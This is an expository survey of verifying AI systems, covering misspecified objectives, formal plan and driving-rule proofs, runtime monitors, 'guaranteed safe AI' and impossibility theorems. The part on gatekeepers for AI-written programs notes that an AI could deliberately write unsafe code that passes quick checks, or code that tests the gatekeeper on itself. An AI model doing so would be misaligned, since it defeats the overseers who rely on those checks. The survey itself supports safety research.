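The forum post *On the fragility of values* gives a toy model of how a specification can go wrong in this way. Suppose the true utility U of a world is the minimum of a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy. A machine that maximises U can't neglect any of them to improve the others. Now suppose somebody forgets autonomy and writes V, the minimum of the remaining 99. A machine that maximises V has no reason to provide any autonomy, so U will probably be zero.

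U and V give different numbers only when autonomy is the lowest of the hundred components. If each component were equally likely to be lowest, they would differ in 1% of cases, and a few hundred judgements would probably expose the mistake. But suppose people in ordinary life nearly always have a fair amount of autonomy, so it is the lowest component in only one case in a million. V then has a 93% chance of agreeing with all 70,000 judgements. The guarantee that V's error rate is below 1% is true, but it gives no protection against a machine that maximises V.

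A commenter objected that a machine may produce something without aiming at it, as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. Autonomy might survive even if the specification omitted it, because it helps people achieve their other goals. This is possible, but the post's author replied that most things nobody aims at don't get made, and that industry mass-produces very few of the possible molecules. Anyone relying on the by-product argument would need to show that it holds for every component they might have forgotten.

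*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies forgotten components in a more general model. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores. Because attention is limited, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

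Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that no score can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards its two targets, utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four scores are 5. If the system continues, utility falls to about 14, with both targets at about 7 and nothing left for diversity or well-being. The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14, so someone who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

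The loss in this example is modest because the scores can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Utility must increase with every attribute that people care about, and the attributes must compete for limited resources. The machine's objective must increase with each attribute it includes, but leave at least one out. For any level of utility u, however low, complete optimisation then drives utility below u if two further conditions hold:

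- For every level of utility, the set of achievable states that are at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Among the achievable states with utility of at least u, the machine's objective rates one highest. From that state, the machine can still raise the rating by slightly reducing an omitted attribute to increase one that the objective includes. The highest-rated achievable states must therefore have utility below u.

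The compactness condition can fail, for example if the machine can always exchange one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue and the two are always worth the same. The machine could then keep trading forever without changing utility. But people usually value something more as it becomes scarce, so the condition is realistic for many things they care about.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable machine that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An incompetent machine is much safer, because a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

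A message of k bits can convey at most k bits of information about what its author wants. If human values are complex, as Marklund and colleagues assume, a specification short enough to check with 70,000 judgements may therefore be too short for a very capable machine to follow safely. Someone who thinks values have a short description can reject that assumption, but would then have to produce the description.

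### How to limit the damage

*On the fragility of values* itself argues that values are fragile only while people are writing them down. Once U includes every component, a small mistake does little harm. Suppose the machine maximises U + W, where W is an error that is always between 0 and 1. Let A be the plan it chooses and B the best plan according to U. A's total is at least as high as B's, and their values of W differ by at most 1, so A's value of U is at most 1 lower than B's.

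The argument is correct, and Brown and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that a robot with nearly the right rewards loses little in any world. But it requires the error to be small for *every* outcome. V doesn't satisfy this, because a world with no autonomy and plenty of everything else has a high V and a U of zero. Random judgements can show that errors are rare, but not that the largest one is small. Showing that would require an argument that covers every outcome, or a test of every state, like the one with the gambles.

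The other way to limit the damage is to optimise less. A commenter on the same post observed that people behave fairly well towards one another with only a rough grasp of each other's values. People also consider few options and usually hear complaints before they have gone very far. Großmann cites experiments from 2023 in which optimising an imperfect measure more strongly at first improved performance on a better measure, then made it worse. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

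The recommendation system should stop when all four scores are 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid harm. The first is for the machine to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If its objective also weighs the other attributes correctly, any increase in that objective is a real improvement. This is hard when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always includes whatever they currently care about most. They are then sure to gain at first, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If it can waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees that they won't lose.

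The number of judgements also becomes manageable if the machine has few options. Suppose it uses a 1,000-bit specification to choose among ten plans. The chance that the specification misjudges at least one of them is at most ten times its error rate. An error rate of 0.01% would keep that chance to at most one in a thousand, and would take about 7 million judgements to establish. This limit holds only if the ten plans come from the same source as the test cases, so it doesn't apply if the machine can devise its own plans.

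## How does verifying a plan differ from verifying a program?

Even a specification that ranks every outcome correctly does little good if the machine wrongly predicts what its actions will cause. Verification therefore has to cover the machine's plans as well as its program. Proofs about plans depend on a model of the world, which is harder to get right than a model of a processor because the designers of a robot or a car only partly know its surroundings.

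Meeting a reasonable requirement can also do harm solely because the world model contains a false assumption about the environment, as Russell and colleagues point out. Suppose a firefighting robot must "spray water on any fire", and its designers assumed that only wood and paper would burn. In a kitchen oil fire, the robot meets its requirement and spreads the fire.

### A plan that a machine can check completely

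The easiest plans to verify belong to *classical planning*, where every action has a known effect and nothing changes unless the planner acts. A state is a list of facts, and any fact not on the list is false. Each action has a precondition, some facts that it adds and some that it deletes. Here are three actions for delivering a parcel:

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
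| Load | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van | parcel at depot |
| Drive | van at depot | van at hospital | van at depot |
| Unload | van at hospital, parcel in van | parcel at hospital | parcel in van |

The van and the parcel start at the depot, and the goal is "parcel at hospital". To check the plan "load, drive, unload", we go through it one action at a time:

1. The precondition of "load" holds. The state becomes "van at depot, parcel in van".
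2. The precondition of "drive" holds. The state becomes "van at hospital, parcel in van".
3. The precondition of "unload" holds. The state becomes "van at hospital, parcel at hospital", which includes the goal.

The plan "drive, load, unload" fails at "load" because the van has already left the depot. Checking a plan takes a single pass through its actions, even when finding one is very hard. The original frame problem, which is how to tell what an action leaves unchanged, doesn't arise here because under the rules an action changes only the facts it adds or deletes.

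Real planning problems can have far too many facts to check by hand, so people use programs called validators, but these have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL, a widely used validator, could confuse a fact about the objects OA and OB with a fact about O and AOB, because both pairs spell OAOB when run together. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. Problems from planning competitions had made VAL crash 111 times but hadn't exposed this bug.

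They then defined a valid plan in Isabelle, a theorem prover with a small proof checker at its core. The definition took 50 lines, against 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, although the two don't support exactly the same features. They wrote a faster validator and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. On most of the competition problems it ran about as fast as VAL. Users still have to trust Isabelle, the definition, and the unverified code that reads the input files and handles the command line.

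In *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020) later published verified checkers for a second planning language. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers proofs that no plan exists for problems where timing matters. Such proofs could be useful for safety, because showing that a machine can't reach a harmful state amounts to showing that no plan leads there.

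This is about as good as plan verification gets, and the parcel may still not arrive. The certificate covers the actions as the table describes them. If a flood has closed the road, the table is wrong about "drive". If a thief empties the van, something other than the planner has changed the situation. The goal doesn't mention time, so a parcel of blood that arrives a week late satisfies it. Somebody wrote the table for this one job, and it hasn't had the years of use by other people that tend to expose mistakes in the model of a common processor.

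### A safe following distance

Road traffic is a harder case, because cars move continuously and other people drive most of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and wanted proofs because testing alone would take too long. They estimated that a company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it causes fewer than one death per billion hours, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

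They could not prove that a car will never have an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. They proved instead that a car that follows the rules will never *cause* one. Defining "cause" took some care, and they based their definition on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The simplest of their five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. It requires a gap between the cars of at least

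d = v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by at most a. Afterwards it brakes by at least b_min, while the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

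Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m while it responds, reaching 22 m/s, and then another 60.5 m while it brakes. The front car covers 25 m. The gap therefore has to be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The proof that this is enough is by induction. As long as the gap is at least d, the rear car may drive as it likes within its limits. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has t seconds to respond, then must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of d, the rear car can't hit the front car during this time. Once the gap is safe, the same argument applies again.

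Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked a version of this proof with a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Their loop invariant is that if the rear car braked at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car would stop no farther along the road than the front car. They also proved that d is the shortest safe distance, since any smaller gap allows a collision. To test controllers in simulation, they translated the rules into Python and proved that the translation preserves safety. That proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, which is the shortcut Hatfield-Dodds warned about, but Strauss and Mitsch mention a known way to avoid it.

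The machine-checked theorem includes the precondition that b_min must be smaller than b_max. The 2017 proof uses this in passing, but the statement of the result omits it. Without it, the formula can give an unsafe distance. If the two numbers are swapped, so that the rear car has the better brakes, the formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 m. But in the first second the rear car covers 21 m and the front car 18 m, so the gap shrinks by 3 m and the cars collide.

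The formula fails here because it compares only where the cars finally stop. The rear car would stop behind the front car, but only if it could pass through the front car on the way. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) discovered this problem and worked out a correction, which gives 7.5 m for the swapped brakes.

### When the road doesn't match the model

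With the original numbers but ice on the road, the front car's tyres might be on a clear strip, so it could still brake at 8 m/s², while the rear car, slightly to one side, could manage only 3 m/s². The rear car would then need a gap of 76.7 m. If it kept the 56.5 m that the rule prescribes and the front car braked hard, it could hit the front car at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

The proof is correct, because the theorem covers only a rear car that brakes by at least 4 m/s². The proof about binary search also relied on a model that didn't match reality, in its case a model of the machine. Bloch could fix that program once by looking up the size of Java's integers, but nobody can look up the right b_min, because it depends on the hand-sized patch of road under each tyre. If both cars were on the ice and neither could brake harder than 3 m/s², a gap of 35 m would be enough.

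A very cautious value would keep the theorem true on almost every road, but it would require gaps too long for ordinary driving. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. When both cars have good grip, the rear car needs a gap of about 40 m. When the rear car is on ice and the front car is not, it needs almost 700 m. Other drivers are unlikely to tolerate a gap that long when the road is dry.

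The front car can also break the model by stopping faster than any brakes allow, for example if it hits a boulder that falls onto the road. Setting b_max to infinity would allow for this, but then every moving car would have to be treated as parked, and the gap in our example would grow to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they suggest that regulators choose reasonable values for the parameters. The choice of b_max therefore depends partly on how much risk a society will accept to keep traffic moving. No one has to weigh such a risk to determine how many bits a processor uses for a number.

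Koopman and colleagues suggest separating the proof from the guesswork. Engineers would divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as "flat, dry motorway at about 55 miles an hour" or "hill with patches of ice", and prove a safe distance for each. The car would then use whatever evidence it has to decide which set applies. If the temperature is near freezing and a bridge is coming up, it should switch to the set that includes ice before it sees any. Uncertainty remains, as they acknowledge, but only about whether the car has chosen the right set, which people can investigate with weather records and road tests.

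### Checking the model while the machine runs

A machine can also watch for signs that its model is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from the admission that any model we could build "necessarily deviates from the real world". Their method turns a verified model into a *runtime monitor*, a small check that runs alongside the machine:

1. Engineers prove that every state the model can reach from a safe starting state is safe.
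2. From the model, a theorem prover derives a formula about two successive sets of measurements. The formula is true only if the model allows the first to lead to the second.
3. While the machine runs, the monitor puts the actual measurements into the formula. If the formula is true, the safety theorem applies to the new state. If not, a simple fallback takes over, such as braking.

The hard reasoning happens in advance, so the running machine only has to do arithmetic. A monitor for the car-following rule accepts a situation if either the gap is at least d and both cars are within their limits, or the gap is at most d and the rear car is stationary or braking by at least b_min. Strauss and Mitsch tested such a monitor in a simulation where the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too many. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented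 the collision that followed.

Monitors deal better with a faulty controller than with a faulty world model. A monitor can inspect a command before the machine carries it out and replace a bad one, but it can detect a mistake about the physical world only from the mistake's effects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that monitors can detect such mistakes at the earliest possible moment, but that may still be too late. On the icy road, the first sign comes when the rear car is already braking as hard as it can and slows at 3 m/s² instead of 4.

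It is more useful to test an assumption before anything depends on it. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could try its brakes occasionally to check whether they still work as well as expected. But designers have to know which assumptions to test. A monitor for a model of two cars compares only the cars' positions, speeds and accelerations, so it would not raise an alarm about a child standing between parked vans.

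A monitor also needs a fallback that is safe even when the model is wrong. A car can usually slow down and stop. The equivalent is much less clear for a machine that runs a hospital or an electricity grid, where stopping could kill people.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for extending these methods to AI in general comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A *guaranteed safe* system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

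- A world model describes how the system's actions affect everything relevant to safety, including how uncertain the description is.
- A safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The car-following rule fits this pattern quite well. The equations of motion and the four parameters are the world model, "do not hit the car in front" is the safety specification, and the theorem prover is the verifier.

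The proposal grades each component separately. The world model has levels 0 to 5, the specification 0 to 7 and the verifier 0 to 10. The table shows some of these levels.

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
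| Safety specification | 1: the intuitions of a group of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automatic search for inputs that make the system fail | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications, level 7 is a specification of values. They include it to complete the scale, and their approach doesn't depend on anyone reaching it. For the verifier, they want level 8 or above. At level 10 the proof is short enough for people to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can rely on a small proof checker.

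Unlike the utility functions discussed earlier, a safety specification must also be something a system can satisfy completely. Once the system has done so, it has no reason to keep searching for a stranger outcome with a higher score. This makes small mistakes in the specification less dangerous, although a system can still satisfy a specification that omits something important.

The examples in the proposal differ greatly in how difficult a world model they need. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the world model is little more than a list of permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, so verifying it is close to ordinary program verification. An AI that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment needs a world model that includes "a model of the human body". No existing model of the body is nearly good enough to support a proof that a treatment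 will work.

People are even harder to model than bodies. For them, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that lists everything a person *might* do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. The car-following rule does this for the driver in front by allowing for any braking up to b_max. The method needs no psychology, but it makes the system more cautious as the list grows, and a system that had to allow for everything a customer might do with a kitchen knife could never sell one.

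Dalrymple works at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, and set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach. The 2024 proposal describes several of its examples as practical now or soon, while others are still ambitions.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough, and they give three replies.

Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it says is safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a machine that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, the guarantee for an hour is 99.64%. That allows a failure in about one hour in 280, whereas Mobileye's target was one death per billion hours. The arithmetic is sound, but the proof cannot supply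 ε. People have to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide to how often a model will fail in new situations.

They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. The AI needs to predict well only along the path it chooses, and it can correct itself on the way, much as a chess player can win without being able to describe every position that could have arisen. A verifier needs a model that is right about everything the system might do and that people can inspect.

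Their last reply, and their best, is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Anyone who reads the car-following rule can see that it assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s², and can ask whether that holds on ice. A car whose only evidence of safety is a million miles without a crash also depends on its brakes, but nobody can say how much grip it needs. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and some strategies need weaker assumptions than others. A company that tries a delivery robot in one street and watches what happens needs to assume only that it will notice a problem in time to stop the robot.

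### The dispute over modelling the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of proposals to verify AI systems that act in the physical world. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A proof must start from such rules, so a proof about what an AI will do to people or ecosystems would rest on a rough approximation.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both *Provably safe systems* and the 2024 proposal, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He replied that physicists do have complete fundamental laws for everything in ordinary life, and that these laws break down only in extreme conditions, such as in black holes. Engineers have built their own models on these laws, and researchers are beginning to write some of them in Lean.

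Other participants then argued about whether physics really is complete in this sense. One maintained that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water from the known laws alone. But he accepted that real computers can't come close, because exact calculations from those laws could handle a nucleus of only about two particles, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. His opponent pointed out that engineers connect the levels of description partly by measurement, not by deriving one level from another. The first participant still disagreed about water, but said he probably agreed with his opponent about formal verification.

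Omohundro can therefore be right about the fundamental laws without having answered Dickson. A world model has to be small enough to compute with, and the known laws don't provide one for a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

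Omohundro's stronger reply is that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable, as they did with seL4. He also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. He seems to have been right, since agents completed 27 of 43 Lean projects. Easier proofs would make it practical to verify far more software and hardware, but they would not establish how slippery the road is under a car.

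Good design also helps much less with a system's surroundings than with the system itself. A participant who strongly supports verified software gave the example of a program that controls two motors. Engineers could prove that it never runs them in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. But they would need a description of every old database server on the Internet, including the bugs nobody has found, to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger one of those bugs. Servers are a relatively easy case because they run exact code. Proving that a new piece of DNA could never harm anyone would require the same kind of knowledge about living things.

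Some defenders complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than they had made. The complaint is partly right. The 2024 proposal requires only guarantees relative to a world model, and it allows limits on probability as well as proofs. When another participant asked Omohundro whether he thought anyone could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he answered that his own aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. Dickson's objection has less force against that much more modest aim.

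But the stronger claim Dickson discusses does have a basis in the 2024 proposal. Its examples include household robots, and part of their specification is that no harm comes to humans. Guaranteeing that would require a world model that covers stairs, allergies and toddlers.

The proposal also mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof of this could treat the synthesiser as a machine that compares each order with a list and refuses any match. The synthesiser's designers could choose its parts with the proof in mind, and Dickson's argument would be only a small obstacle to the proof. Which sequences belong on the list is a question about biology, and his objection applies in full to that question.

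## Do impossibility theorems rule out verifying an AI system against its specification?

Even with a specification they trust and an accurate enough world model, people still have to show that a particular AI system meets the specification. Several recent papers use theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s to argue that this is impossible for a sufficiently general system. The theorems are correct, but they apply to sorting programs as much as to AI.

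### Rice's theorem

*Rice's theorem*, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack, such as "sorts every list" or "never sends an email". It doesn't cover "has fewer than 100 lines", which is a property of the text and can be checked by counting.

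The proof starts from Alan Turing's *halting problem*. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text as input and uses D to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. G loops forever if D outputs yes, and stops if D outputs no. When we run G on its own text, it halts exactly when D's output is that it won't. D is therefore wrong about G, so no such D exists.

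Now suppose a checker could decide some property of behaviour, such as "never opens the safe". We could use it to find out whether any program M halts on any input i:

1. Let z be a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. Suppose z has the property. (If it doesn't, swap "has" and "lacks" below.)
2. Choose a program q that lacks the property, such as one that opens the safe.
3. Write a program r that runs M on i without any visible effect and, if M halts, goes on to behave like q.
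4. Ask the checker about r. If M never halts, r behaves like z and has the property. If M halts, r behaves like q and lacks it.

We could use the checker's answer to determine whether M halts on i. No program can do that for every M and i, so the checker can't exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction, with a program that harms people instead of one that opens a safe.

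### Neural networks

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. Its inputs have a fixed length, so in principle a program could try them all. But this is impractical even for small inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and at 8 bits each there are about 10^7,398 such pictures.

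Verification tools therefore work from the structure of the network. In a common design, each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and simple properties are easy to check. But 300 units have up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of zero and non-zero outputs.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of these networks is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose one rule of the puzzle is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". A unit that computes x₂ − x₁ − x₃ outputs 1 if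 the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. If we give every rule its own unit and subtract all their outputs from 1, the result is 1 exactly when every rule holds. (A few more units can reject inputs between 0 and 1.) To prove that "the output never reaches 1", a tool has to show that the puzzle has no solution.

Real networks are not usually puzzles in disguise, and tools can verify some of them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest between seven tools on 25 groups of tasks. A tool called α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second. The tasks give a fair idea of what researchers in the field attempt:

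| Network | Parameters | What the tool must prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for questions such as "are you a robot?" | 4,000 | Every point in a small 30-dimensional box gets the right label |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice has one of ten required properties |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged |
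| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Altering some pixels, from one to all of them, leaves the label unchanged |

Most of the properties concern small changes to a particular input, so even a successful proof leaves nearly all possible inputs uncovered. The largest network is far smaller than today's leading language models. Those models are transformers, which are so hard to verify that the ones in the contest had only two or three layers. The contest's transformers labelled about 60% of their test pictures correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary classifiers.

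The question classifier is the closest example of verifying something about language, but another, unverified model first turns each sentence into numbers. The proof covers a box enclosing the numbers for a selection of rewordings, so it doesn't apply to a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

The tools are also much more complicated than a proof checker, and they can be wrong. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. One group of tasks consists entirely of false claims with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that "proves" one probably has a bug.

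The theory is even more discouraging for transformers. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so no method can be fast in every case, whether or not P = NP. But he adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers a procedure that examines an AI system and either certifies it as aligned or refuses. Three properties would be desirable. (The names are from the version of May 2026; the version of March has a different name for completeness.)

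- Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast on every system. If the systems include sufficiently large neural networks and P is not equal to NP, a sound and complete procedure must be slow on some of those networks. If they also include systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow procedure. Agarwal points out that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context and precision are limited.

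Not every non-trivial property of a network is hard to check. For example, running the network once settles whether it answers yes to a particular question. But Katz and colleagues showed that some properties are hard to check, and a specification of values would very likely include some of those.

The other argument is statistical and resembles Santos-Grueiro's about behavioural tests. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and Agarwal assumes that some aligned system and some misaligned one will agree on all of them. For example, suppose a system receives a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only when x lies between those numbers, so a tester who never tries such an x can't tell them apart.

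This is a good argument about testing, but it doesn't extend to proof. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure access to the system itself, so the procedure could read θ and compare it with 0.05. Likewise, the induction proof about our sorting program covers infinitely many lists without running the program on any of them. Agarwal's introduction mentions sorting as a case where people can prove that every output is correct.

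The trilemma holds without this argument, because the argument from hardness already establishes it. But it is then a fairly modest result. It means that a fast procedure that never certifies a misaligned system must refuse to certify some aligned ones.

### Undecidable or merely slow

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches the same trilemma without assuming that the verifier only tries inputs. He also separates questions that no program can answer from questions that merely take too long. For a system that doesn't change, the answer depends on what the verifier has to cover:

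- With unlimited inputs and a system that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem makes the question undecidable.
- With one fixed, finite system and environment, a program can search every possibility. In the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, so the search probably takes exponentially long. Chess has only about 10^44 positions, but nobody can search them all.
- With all finite systems and environments at once, the question is undecidable again.

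The last of these results, Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, is that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. For any machine M, we can write a statement that describes a finite grid, with time along one side and memory along the other, in which M starts, follows its rules and halts. Such a grid exists exactly when M halts, so the statement "there is no such grid" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If a program could list all such truths, we could confirm that a machine never halts by waiting for its statement to appear in the list. No program can confirm this for every machine that never halts.

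The PSPACE result assumes that a specification for a self-improving agent needs a logic with unrestricted recursion, which Gumbau Mezquita says but doesn't prove. For a rule such as "never reach a bad state", the search takes time roughly proportional to the number of states. That is still infeasible for a large machine, because m bits of memory allow 2^m states.

None of this shows that a particular machine is impossible to verify, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that verifying a fixed finite machine is decidable in principle. Engineers usually want a theorem about the machine they will build, not about every finite machine. Some statements about all finite structures are also easy to prove, such as that every non-empty finite queue has someone at the front. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system could turn into any of these machines, but this raises a separate question about the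 system's successors.

### A rulebook for programs

In Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The programming language can express any computation, and programs may use unlimited time and memory. The rules concern only what a program visibly does. Every approval or refusal must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

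If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", the number of steps it takes to open the safe certifies the violation. But no sound proof system can certify every program that follows the rule. Two other rules are harder to verify. One requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, and the other requires it to answer every request eventually. For each of these, no sound proof system can prove compliance for every program that complies, or prove a violation for every program that doesn't.

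We can even write a safe program that a given sound rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, because the program would then find it and open the safe. So the search never ends and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

A time limit makes every rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code, then break the rule if approved or follow it if rejected. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take about as long as the limit on some programs, so checking them is little faster than running them in a sandbox.

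These theorems are about computability, and the act they forbid is a single instruction, which doesn't model harm. They also don't establish how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs his methods could classify, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Unsafe programs that pass a quick check seem to arise rarely by chance, but an AI trying to get past the gatekeeper could write one deliberately.

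### From "no general procedure" to "no verified system"

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. This doesn't follow, because we can sometimes prove what a particular program does even when its language can express any computation. C is such a language, apart from limits on memory, and the seL4 kernel, which is written in C, has been proved to meet its specification.

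Undecidability concerns an infinite family of questions. Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly, yet we can prove in a few lines that our own program does. So the theorem doesn't, by itself, rule out a proof that a particular AI system meets its specification.

Omohundro's reply to Dickson, that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, applies here too. They write the program and its proof together, and if the proof becomes too hard, they change the program. Linux relies on this approach when it loads small extensions called eBPF programs. Its verifier admits only those it can show to be safe, so it may refuse a safe extension, which the programmer then has to rewrite. In Agarwal's terms, Linux gives up completeness. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work this way if some checkable list includes every program it must admit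 and none that it must refuse.

Some verification tools accept programs written without a proof in mind. An annual contest tests these tools on C and Java programs, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th contest. Rice's theorem implies only that a tool that is never wrong must fail to reach a verdict on some programs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same reply to AI. They suggest starting with a finite set of models that have the desired property and operations that preserve it. Anything built from these also has the property, which gives infinitely many verified systems. In their simplest construction, a judge program J checks each output of a model before anyone receives it. If J rejects the output, the system returns a default answer that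 J accepts. The system then satisfies J on every input, however large the model is, as long as the model and J always halt and an acceptable default always exists.

The proof is easy because it leaves the hard part, judging outputs, to J. For human values, J would have to identify every unacceptable output, so writing J would be as hard as writing the specification. J also checks only one output at a time. An agent runs a language model in a loop, and a series of acceptable outputs can add up to something J would have rejected. If the loop never ends, there may be no final output for J to check.

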